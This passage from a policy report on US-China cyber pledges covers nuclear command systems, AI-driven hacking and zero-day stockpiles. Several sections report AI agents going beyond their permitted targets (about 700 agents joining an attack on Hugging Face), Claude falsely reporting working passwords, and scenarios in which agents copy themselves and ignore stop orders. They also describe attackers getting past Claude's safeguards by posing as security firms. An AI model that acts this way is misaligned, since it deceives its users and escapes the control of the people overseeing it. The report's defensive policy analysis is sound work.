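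China's leaders would then have to consider whether they might lose the ability to retaliate. They could disperse their missiles, raise their alert level, or give local commanders authority to launch if communications failed. American intelligence might detect these defensive steps and mistake them for preparations for an attack, even though neither government wanted a nuclear war.

The same intrusion would not alarm China and the United States equally. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and its experts fear that American hackers could help disable them in a first strike. They know the United States has looked for ways to use hacking to stop North Korean missiles before launch. But Chinese experts may underestimate how threatening Chinese spying looks in Washington, because they assume Americans understand that China's arsenal is too small to destroy the American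 one.

Hackers can cause this kind of alarm without knowing they have entered a nuclear system, because the details of these systems are so secret. A hacker who enters a power company that supplies a missile base, or a satellite network that mainly carries ordinary military messages, might consider it a routine operation. Officials who already expect an attack could also mistake a simple malfunction for one.

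These scenarios are plausible, but no publicly known hack has brought two countries close to nuclear war. The paper also acknowledges that spying can sometimes calm a crisis by showing that the other side is not preparing to attack. That makes a ban on all intrusions harder to justify than a ban on interfering with warning or communications.

### What the American and Chinese experts suggested

The group firmly recommended some measures and only explored others.

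| Measure | What it would involve | Difficulties and support |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Checking each cyber operation for political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal risks | Either country could do it alone and in secret |
| Safer nuclear systems | Isolating networks, adding backups, and avoiding quick-launch policies | China fears that some American improvements would help a first strike |
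| No intrusion into core NC3 | Agreeing on what is off limits, or withdrawing after a complaint | Chinese experts were generally in favour and American experts mostly against |
| Approval by top leaders | Reserving any decision to attack NC3 for the authority that could order nuclear use | Neither country would have to describe its systems |
| Protection of key satellites | Ruling out some or all attacks on satellites used for nuclear warning and communications | Easier to define than NC3 as a whole |
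| Control of third parties | Restraining proxies, hackers on their territory, users of their tools, and close allies | American experts were in favour, but Chinese experts doubted it was feasible |
| Regular talks | Discussing which actions each finds threatening, and using existing hotlines and technical contacts | Broad support, though some Chinese experts thought the stronger side would gain more |

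The experts considered three ways to define the ban on intrusions. The governments could agree on a general description of core NC3, such as command posts, warning systems, weapons and the links between them. This would be the most ambitious option, particularly if it included power supplies. Each side could instead give the other a list of protected systems, but it would have to reveal some of its most sensitive networks and accept that hackers might enter the unlisted ones by mistake. Or they could exchange no descriptions, and a country that found an intruder would complain and expect the other to withdraw or give a reassuring explanation.

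The third version best suits two governments that keep so much secret. The victim would still have to reveal that it had found the intruder and that the system was important, and the intruder would have to admit, at least privately, that it had been there. Beijing's public denials about Volt Typhoon suggest that such an admission would be difficult, although withdrawing quietly might be easier than confessing.

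American experts objected that a ban could weaken deterrence. They assumed China would start any war, and they wanted to keep the option of using cyberattacks to limit its ability to escalate with missiles. They also doubted that China would keep its word or that anyone could check whether it did. Chinese participants replied that their country would not be inclined to hack American NC3, because they doubted it could do so effectively. They said this two years before Volt Typhoon was exposed, and it would reassure fewer Americans now.

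The American objection is serious because a country that stays out of these networks in peacetime will find it much harder to attack them in war. But the strength of the objection depends on how likely such an attack is to work. A cyberattack that disabled only part of China's arsenal could leave its leaders frightened, poorly informed and still able to launch the rest. The experts who wanted to keep the option therefore also needed to show that using it would not cause the escalation they hoped to prevent, and the joint report does not settle that question.

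Some of the measures don't require agreement. In *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), Perkovich and Levite urged the United States and China to act without waiting for each other. A US president can order a review of every operation that might touch a Chinese warning system, and would benefit even if Beijing did nothing similar. Americans and Russians also discussed the subject in 2020 and 2021, in a Track II dialogue organised by NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear risks.

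### How AI-driven intrusion changes the risk

In 2021, Levite and colleagues worried mainly about AI inside the nuclear systems themselves. They warned that it could make warning networks harder for operators to understand and contribute to a false alarm or a misdiagnosed fault. Intruders that use AI raise some different problems, though there is no public evidence that an autonomous agent has entered either country's NC3.

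An agent told to map a military supply network might follow a connection into a system that also supports nuclear forces. Human hackers make this mistake too, but they may notice an unfamiliar name or unusual equipment and stop to ask. An agent might continue unless its instructions covered that situation. Its operators would struggle to write those instructions because they don't know which Chinese or American systems have nuclear roles.

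AI would also make internal review less reliable. If an agent chooses its targets and methods during the operation, a leader could approve the plan without knowing that the agent might reach a nuclear network.

AI agents might also make it harder for a government to withdraw from a network after a complaint. It can order its own staff to leave, but an agent that has copied itself or stopped reporting may not receive the order. The victim would then see the intrusion continue after the other government had promised to end it, which could be worse than no promise. A country should therefore not send an agent near nuclear command systems unless it can reliably stop the agent.

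Finally, agents could produce many more intrusions at once. A defender may treat one piece of spyware as espionage, but may take fifty found in an hour as the start of an attack. Better AI tools for defence could help by distinguishing faults from intrusions more quickly, but they could also uncover old spyware during a crisis, when its discovery would be most alarming.

### Comparing the two promises

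Both countries have an interest in each promise, but the nuclear one matters more to them and would require them to give up more. Neither would gain much in peacetime from falsifying the other's bank records, so they would give up little by promising not to. Their shared interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war is much greater, and it would survive even if trade between them collapsed. But each military also sees possible advantages in being able to disrupt the other's command systems.

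The scope of a pledge is easier to define for financial records than for nuclear command systems. Two governments could agree that nobody may change a balance, forge a payment instruction or alter a price without permission, and neither would need to reveal how its banks work. For nuclear command systems, they would have to decide whether to include a shared satellite, a conventional missile unit or a local power company, and officials on both sides could disagree in good faith.

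A breach would probably also be easier to detect in finance than in nuclear systems, because banks keep overlapping records and a false one will often conflict with somebody else's. But slow corruption of these records could escape notice for months, and even an obvious forgery doesn't reveal who made it. In nuclear systems, a well-hidden spy may produce no visible effect. A government that found one might keep quiet to protect its own methods, so the other side could not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of compliance.

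The financial promise should therefore be the easier one to negotiate, and China and the United States could add it to a wider infrastructure pledge as a single clause. The clause should cover named types of records and forged payments, while the wider pledge covers disruption of payment services along with power and water. The clause's benefits would be modest, because both governments already seem to refrain from such attacks.

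The nuclear promise needs separate talks that include the armed forces, since diplomats and finance officials can't speak for the people who run these systems. A realistic first version would forbid interference with nuclear warning and communications in peacetime, require the top leader's approval for any operation aimed at them, and set up a private channel for asking an intruder to leave. It would permit some spying, which would leave much of the danger in place. But the two countries could agree to it without publishing a map of their nuclear networks, and they would not have to delay a pledge on water and power until the nuclear talks finished.

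## Should a pledge name AI or cover every cyberattack?

A pledge should probably forbid cyberattacks that disrupt civilian infrastructure, whether or not the attackers use AI. A blackout does the same harm either way, and the victims may never find out how the hackers caused it. But AI agents add a danger that a general ban would miss, because they can stray into systems their operators never meant to enter. That justifies adding a clause on controlling agents.

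### The hackers who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

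The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, looking for flaws, trying stolen passwords and sorting through stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking the results and approving the attack.

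Claude also falsely reported that it had working passwords and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. IAPS notes that the campaign exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing software fixes, and did not show that good defences had become useless.

Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, so its report is strong evidence of how they used Claude. The evidence of who they were is weaker, because the report does not explain how Anthropic tied the group to the Chinese state. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues hacking groups, describes only a "likely China nexus". The campaign was espionage, which a pledge against disruptive attacks would not cover, although the hackers seem to have passed lasting access to other teams.

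### Tests on simulated networks

A year later, the newest models could break into a network in a test without anyone approving their steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on the hardest simulated network that this government body had built. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Zero Energy, despite its name, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power company, and that the models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. The institute gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

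GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

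The institute had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks, but not this time. The models devised their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. Less than eight months earlier, in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

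The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, similar to starting partly inside the network. Some of Windows' own protections were off, and the machines lacked the latest security fixes. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

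Most importantly, nobody was defending the network, so the test could not show whether a model can avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Defenders can make a large difference. In a 2026 exercise, CISA's testers got into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility's staff quickly isolated them, while the government organisation did not act on its security alerts (Starks, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, 2026).

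On the other hand, the institute considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better setup or a human helper might improve them. The results are strong evidence that a model can plan and complete a long intrusion alone, but much weaker evidence about whether it could black out a city.

### What is known about industrial systems

The evidence on industrial equipment is more limited. Cooling Tower, a simulated network from the AI Security Institute, focuses on industrial control systems. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete it, though the institute warned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks. The institute reported that a newer version then succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was also small and undefended, and the model began with access to it.

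The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used a more realistic target, a working model of a water treatment plant that it keeps for security research. Its researchers gave Claude special tools and had it reproduce attacks on the model plant. Anthropic reports that, by the researchers' estimate, Claude did several weeks' work in three hours. This was only a test rig, but the result suggests that AI can shorten the preparation that Assante and Lee thought would slow attackers down.

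No AI agent is publicly known to have shut down a working power grid or waterworks on its own. The closest reported case of physical disruption is the October attack on refrigerators in French grocery stores, if Bessent was right that the hackers used a Chinese model. He did not say how much of the attack the model carried out.

### The rise in attacks since September

On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match the models' progress. But in late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The NCSC considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind.

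American agencies gave similar warnings in early December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to "at least October" and describes targets in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations.

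The agencies probably have the trend right, since two governments noticed it independently, but they have published few numbers. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI named no victims and gave no count, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. The FBI describes break-ins and data theft, not blackouts. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

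### One blackout under four rules

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in the software that a power company's staff use to log in from home. An officer reads the model's findings and approves a break-in. Weeks later, a script, an ordinary program that follows fixed instructions, opens the circuit breakers and cuts off power to a city.

| Design of the pledge | Would this blackout break it? | What the victim would have to show |
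|---|---|---|
| Ban on effects, whatever the technology | Yes | That the other government's hackers caused the blackout |
| Ban on AI-enabled attacks | Arguably | The same, and that AI did a substantial part of the work |
| Ban on autonomous attacks without human approval | Probably not | The same, and that nobody approved a step that needed approval |
| Limits on who may obtain capable models | No, unless someone gave the model to a forbidden user | Where the attackers got the model |

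The attack would most clearly violate a ban on effects, because the city has lost power and nobody needs to know how the hackers found the flaw. It would be a violation whether a person did everything by hand or an AI agent did. But the ban would not cover the weeks the hackers spent inside the company's network unless the pledge also banned keeping access.

Under a ban on AI-enabled attacks, the two governments would argue about how much the AI had done. The victim could say that there would have been no attack without the flaw the AI found. The attacker could reply that finding a flaw is research, that an officer made the decision and that the script contained no AI. Both positions are reasonable, so the governments could spend months on this question even though they agreed that an attack had blacked out a city.

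How much a ban on autonomous attacks restricts depends on which steps a person must approve. The officer approved entry, and a government could easily claim that this approval covered everything that followed. The rule would be stricter if a person had to approve the disruption itself, shortly beforehand. Even so, the operators in the Claude campaign took only minutes to approve hours of the model's work, so approval might involve little scrutiny.

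The US government may not want this rule either. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for disruption as well as defence, according to Kraprayoon and Ee in *When AI runs the operations*. But US officials could accept a narrow requirement that a named person approve any attack on infrastructure, because AI agents could still do much of the preparation.

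Limits on who may obtain capable models work differently, because they are meant to stop an attack before it begins. Companies such as OpenAI already have some. Only approved security specialists can use the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests. OpenAI also reports that, in tests with prompts meant to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can still keep trying, however. The hackers in the 2025 campaign got past Claude's training by pretending to work for security companies.

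These limits also fail once a tool is public. ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI to test networks for weaknesses, came out in July 2026, and hackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on October 8. Yet ThreatRoundup reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed online between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after October 8. Some of the panels belonged to legitimate testers.

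Access limits may stop many criminals, but they would do little to restrain the two governments, which can use their own countries' models. It would also be hard to persuade Beijing to accept them, because officials there reportedly fear that American companies will keep their best models from China. IAPS recommends giving infrastructure operators and other defenders early access to strong models, a step that would be worth taking with or without a pledge.

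### Could an agent get out of control?

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the most detailed case for treating autonomous agents as a separate danger. These agents would plan and carry out a whole operation without human involvement. As of June 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had used one, but they argued that AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack. They said the main gap was a reliable way to coordinate the tools and decide what to do at the end of the attack.

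Governments have a reason to close that gap and target electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives them power over an opponent. A small country might also want what Dubber and Lazar call a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if the country's leaders are dead or cut off. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push governments to use such agents before testing them properly.

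They think the risk becomes catastrophic if an agent can copy itself. A drone that escapes its operators' control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a software agent could keep running by spreading parts of itself across computers in many countries and replacing the ones that defenders remove. An agent built to attack infrastructure might continue its attacks after the war that prompted its release had ended. Removing it might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecoms networks.

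Sceptics could reply that AI agents are too fragile for this, since they fail in unfamiliar situations and an enemy can mislead them. Dubber and Lazar answer that computers communicate in standard formats, which makes networks easier for software to understand than a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that couldn't adapt, spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage. The Zero Energy tests also support their answer, because the models worked through an unfamiliar network for many hours with only a goal to guide them. The passwords that Claude invented in 2025 support the sceptics, but an unreliable agent can still be dangerous, because it may misunderstand a power plant and damage it by accident.

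A second reply is that defenders would notice the huge files that a copied model needs. Dubber and Lazar point to several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody caught in time, and suggest that an agent could install its full model on only a few powerful machines. This makes secret copying plausible, but running the model would be harder to hide, because powerful AI computers are expensive and their owners might well notice someone else using them. They also acknowledge that a model split between distant machines would be slow. A self-repairing global agent therefore remains speculative, though less so than in 2025.

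Smaller failures of control have already happened. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the site, although their operators had meant to keep them isolated.

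These incidents are strong evidence that agents can go beyond their permitted targets even when some leading AI companies are supervising them. They don't show that an agent can survive attempts to remove it. But an agent that strayed into a power company or a missile warning network could cause a crisis between the United States and China even if it were removed quickly.

Dubber and Lazar don't think an international ban is the solution. Offensive software is cheap and easy to leak, its use is easy to deny, and a government can't show an inspector its secret methods without making them useless. Rogue states and criminals would ignore a ban, and it might make defenders less careful. They prefer better detection, divided networks and manual controls that still work when the computers can't be trusted.

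Their objections are convincing against a ban on building such agents, but weaker against a promise by two governments not to release them into each other's infrastructure, because neither side would have to disarm to keep it. Some of their recommendations would even work as promises. For example, they urge governments not to give capable agents to proxies, who may be careless with them. This would be a useful commitment from two countries whose spy agencies use contractors.

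### Reasons to name AI

Dubber and Lazar's argument about control is the best reason to mention AI in a pledge. The UN norm and a ban on deliberate disruption might both fail to cover an AI agent that caused a blackout by accident. The ordinary rules of spying wouldn't help much either, because human spies can usually be told to stop, but an AI agent might not respond to such an order.

Speed and scale are weaker reasons for naming AI. The FBI now advises organisations to set up their systems to cut off intruders automatically, because people may react too slowly. One team with AI agents could also attack many utilities at once, whereas the attack in Ukraine needed several people to operate the controls of three companies. Speed and scale make attacks more dangerous and a pledge more valuable, but a ban on effects such as blackouts would cover attacks regardless of how fast or numerous they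 were.

A pledge that names AI may be politically easier. Trump and Xi have agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, while their governments' regular talks on hacking ended in 2017. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two analysts at the American think tank CNAS, calls military AI the most tractable issue in the AI talks because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. It also raises the question of what should happen when an AI system attacks the wrong target. Negotiators might be able to discuss infrastructure in talks about AI, even if talks about hacking would stall over Volt Typhoon.

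The leaders could still use that opening without limiting the pledge to AI. They could announce a general ban at an AI summit and explain in the introduction that new models had made it urgent.

### Reasons not to limit the pledge to AI

A victim often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. The FBI lists signs of an AI agent at work, including very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly found passwords. Some ARTEX attacks leave the word "artex" in file names. But attackers can remove such names, and the FBI warns that they may alter how their tools identify themselves. They could also slow an agent down to a human pace. In the power company case, the AI might have found the flaw on the attackers' own copy of the software, leaving no trace in the victim's network.

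Human approval is even harder to see, because it happens inside the attacker's organization. Anthropic could describe the approvals in the 2025 campaign only because the hackers used its service. If they had run a model on their own computers, nobody outside the group would have known how closely they supervised it. A rule that depends on human approval would therefore be almost impossible for the other country to check.

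Limiting the pledge to AI could also seem to permit other cyberattacks. Hackers caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine by hand, and American agencies have published no evidence that Volt Typhoon needed AI to get into utilities. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but probably won't change their goals. If the two governments banned only AI-enabled attacks, a lawyer could argue that they had considered attacks without AI and chosen not to ban them. That would be worse than now, when neither government has agreed to exempt any attacks.

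This problem might shrink as AI becomes a normal part of hacking, since a ban on AI-enabled attacks would eventually cover nearly all cyberattacks. But every accusation would still begin with the two governments disputing what software the attackers had used, and they don't agree on what to call the technology.

### A general ban with a clause on agents

The main promise could be that neither government will disrupt the named civilian systems through a cyber operation, "whether or not it uses AI". That wording would make clear that the promise covers attacks by people, and would stop anyone from arguing that an AI agent had acted on its own.

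A second clause could bar both governments from sending an autonomous agent into the other's infrastructure, or into networks connected to it, unless they can reliably stop the agent. Each would also promise not to give such agents to contractors or other proxies, and to report a runaway agent immediately through the AI incident channel. The clause should also apply to spying, because an agent sent only to copy files could still trip a breaker. It would restrict only this method of espionage.

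Neither government could easily check whether the other was following this clause, but each might follow it anyway because an escaped agent could spread back to its own country's networks. Reporting a runaway agent would be harder, since a government would have to admit that it had been inside the network. The two sides could make reporting easier by agreeing that a prompt warning would not count as admitting an attack.

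## Would a pledge require governments to give up hoarded software flaws?

A promise not to disrupt civilian infrastructure would restrict how governments use software flaws, but it would not require them to give any up. The two governments could also agree to report flaws in power and water equipment to the manufacturers. Their spies would lose little, but the agreement would not cover the firewalls and office software through which hackers usually get in. AI may shrink the stockpiles more than a pledge would, by helping others find the same flaws, because a secret flaw loses much of its value once someone else finds it.

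### Why governments keep zero-days

A zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, can let hackers into a system even if its owner has installed every available fix. Intelligence agencies want zero-days to get into the systems of careful targets, and armed forces want them for possible use in a war. If an agency reports a flaw, it gradually loses access as targets install the fix. Defenders may also search their old records for signs that someone used the flaw, and discover past operations.

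Keeping a flaw secret is risky too, because a government's own citizens usually run the same software. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks both used an exploit from the leak. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the leak to demands for more openness about such flaws.

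Hackers can often break into utilities without a zero-day, as they did in Ukraine and Littleton. Volt Typhoon has also used zero-days, but it could still break into American utilities without them.

### How the United States decides

American agencies decide whether to report a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010. For the first three years they mostly ignored it, and only the NSA reviewed its own discoveries, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The current procedure comes from the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017):

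1. An agency that learns of a new, non-public flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their specialists try to settle the matter. If that fails, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
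4. If the decision is to disclose, the agency tells the maker, within seven business days if possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year, or within a business day of learning that someone else is exploiting it.

The board has members from ten government departments and agencies, and none from outside the government. The ten include the CIA and the Defense Department, which want to use flaws in their operations, and departments such as Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want the flaws fixed.

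Members weigh how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They compare these risks with the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and ask whether another method would work as well. They also consider the harm to relations with companies and foreign governments if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

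The exceptions are large. Agencies need not submit a flaw for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms, though Zero Day reports that they must tell the board's chair about it. The charter also excludes the discovery that a device has no security features by design. This matters for power and water companies because many older industrial controllers obey any correctly formatted command that reaches them. If someone worked out how to open a circuit breaker by sending such commands, the board would not review the discovery.

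### What the American figures show

The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had decided to keep in earlier years. ODNI could not tell Congress how many of the 39 flaws the software makers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

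ODNI did not publish the number of flaws the government kept. Officials used to say they disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed. If that held for the 29 new submissions, the board kept no more than three others that year. But nobody has confirmed the percentage for 2023, and it would exclude flaws that agencies bought under non-disclosure agreements, which could be the most valuable. The figures are good evidence that the process leads to some disclosures, but they don't reliably indicate how large the stockpile is.

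The VEP is a policy, so a president can change it without Congress. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist now at Columbia University, told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default and keeping flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them. The 2023 figures are too old to show whether it has done so.

### China's 48-hour rule

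Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within 48 hours of learning of it. The report must identify the product and version and describe how the flaw works and what harm it could do. MIIT shares the reports with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before a fix exists, or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

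The rule has a reasonable defensive purpose, since officials who know about a flaw early can warn power companies and press the maker for a fix. But it also gives the state a steady supply of unfixed flaws. The United States has no general equivalent. The VEP covers only flaws the government itself learns about and doesn't require companies to report any.

*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that CNCERT/CC shares reported flaws with technical partners that include an office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the Chinese military. Earlier research supports the suspicion that the state uses such flaws for hacking. In 2017 Recorded Future found that China's national vulnerability database, which the security ministry runs, tended to publish the most dangerous flaws late, as though someone had first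 checked whether they were useful. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the new reporting rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days.

This is strong evidence that reports can reach the security ministry, but weaker evidence of what happens to them there. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace any flaw that Chinese hackers used back to a company's report. The reports also don't have to include a working exploit, so hackers would still have to build one. Microsoft's suggestion rests mainly on timing, and Chinese hackers could have been using more zero-days for other reasons.

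Companies have reason to take the rule seriously. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, and told the volunteers who maintain it. MIIT suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Alibaba had not made Log4j, so the ministry seems to expect more than the rule's wording requires.

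### How long does a flaw stay secret?

The case for keeping a flaw depends heavily on how soon someone else will find it. The best-known estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017). They examined about 200 zero-days from a private group of exploit developers and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of them in a year.

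If a government has 100 secret flaws and each has the same 5.7 percent chance of discovery every year, about 94 will still be secret after one year and about 89 after two. About half will remain after 12 years, since 0.943^12 is roughly 0.5. If the yearly chance were 50 percent, only half would still be secret after one year.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds a flaw | Basis | Time until half are found | Still secret after three years, out of 100 |
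|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND, 2017 | About 12 years | 84 |
| 15% | Lower rival estimate, 2017 | About 4 years | 61 |
| 20% | Higher rival estimate, 2017 | About 3 years | 51 |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 1 year | 12 or 13 |

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) offers a rival estimate, based on more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android phones and other software, that a second person found 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. The two studies' estimates probably differ because they looked at different kinds of flaws. Professional exploit developers prefer flaws that are hard to find, while many people search popular browsers for bugs, often for a reward. A government's stockpile probably resembles the RAND sample more closely.

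Both studies could miss the discoveries that matter most, those by foreign intelligence services, which don't announce the flaws they find. Flaws can also disappear by accident when a maker rewrites its software, which helps explain why the flaws in the RAND study typically lasted about seven years rather than twelve.

The 50 percent rate illustrates how much the calculation would change if AI made discovery much easier, but no one has measured such a rate.

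### What AI changes

The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws on its own, including zero-days in decades-old code. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits 181 times, compared with twice for Anthropic's previous model. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws. If a flaw had survived decades of human searching, a government agency might have expected to keep it for years.

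Other countries will soon have similar tools. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) cites an American and British evaluation from July that put Kimi K3, a Chinese model anyone can download, about six months behind the leading American models. If Chinese and American agencies run similar models on the same software, they may well find many of the same flaws.

Rival governments searching the same software may also find different flaws. If the software contains only a few serious flaws, two searchers will often find the same one, and reporting it so that it gets fixed stops the rival from using it. If it contains thousands, each government could have a large collection with little overlap, and fixing one flaw would hardly matter. The Mythos results show that there are more flaws than people had found, but not how many remain. The rate of rediscovery has probably risen since 2017,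 but it is unclear by how much.

AI also makes flaws easier to replace, so an agency loses less by disclosing one than it used to. But an agency that expects to lose a flaw within months may be tempted to use it while it still works. It might then break into a foreign utility earlier than it otherwise would to set up access that doesn't depend on the flaw.

Disclosure protects people only once they install the fix, and attackers are often faster. Uren reports that in July 2026 hackers began exploiting a flaw in Fastjson, a popular programming tool from Alibaba, a day after a security company revealed the details. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations had completely fixed only 54 percent of the exploited flaws it tracked in firewalls, VPNs and similar devices, and that the median fix took 32 days. Those figures predate Mythos, and a further increase in reported flaws could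 lengthen the delay, especially for utilities' control systems.

A flaw can therefore stay useful to an attacker long after it is disclosed. Russian hackers were using a zero-day in Zimbra, an email program, by July 2025. Its maker fixed the flaw that November, but Western governments were still warning about the campaign in July 2026.

### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026, American officials and AI companies were arguing about another kind of hidden flaw, this time in encryption. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography,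 newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know are sworn to secrecy.

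Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

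The dispute is about whether the research itself should stop. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that all three had complied. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look for itself at any significant finding. Officials fear, among other things, that China could steal the research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to make these decisions.

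The cryptographer Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries can make the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many academic cryptographers would make the same argument. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

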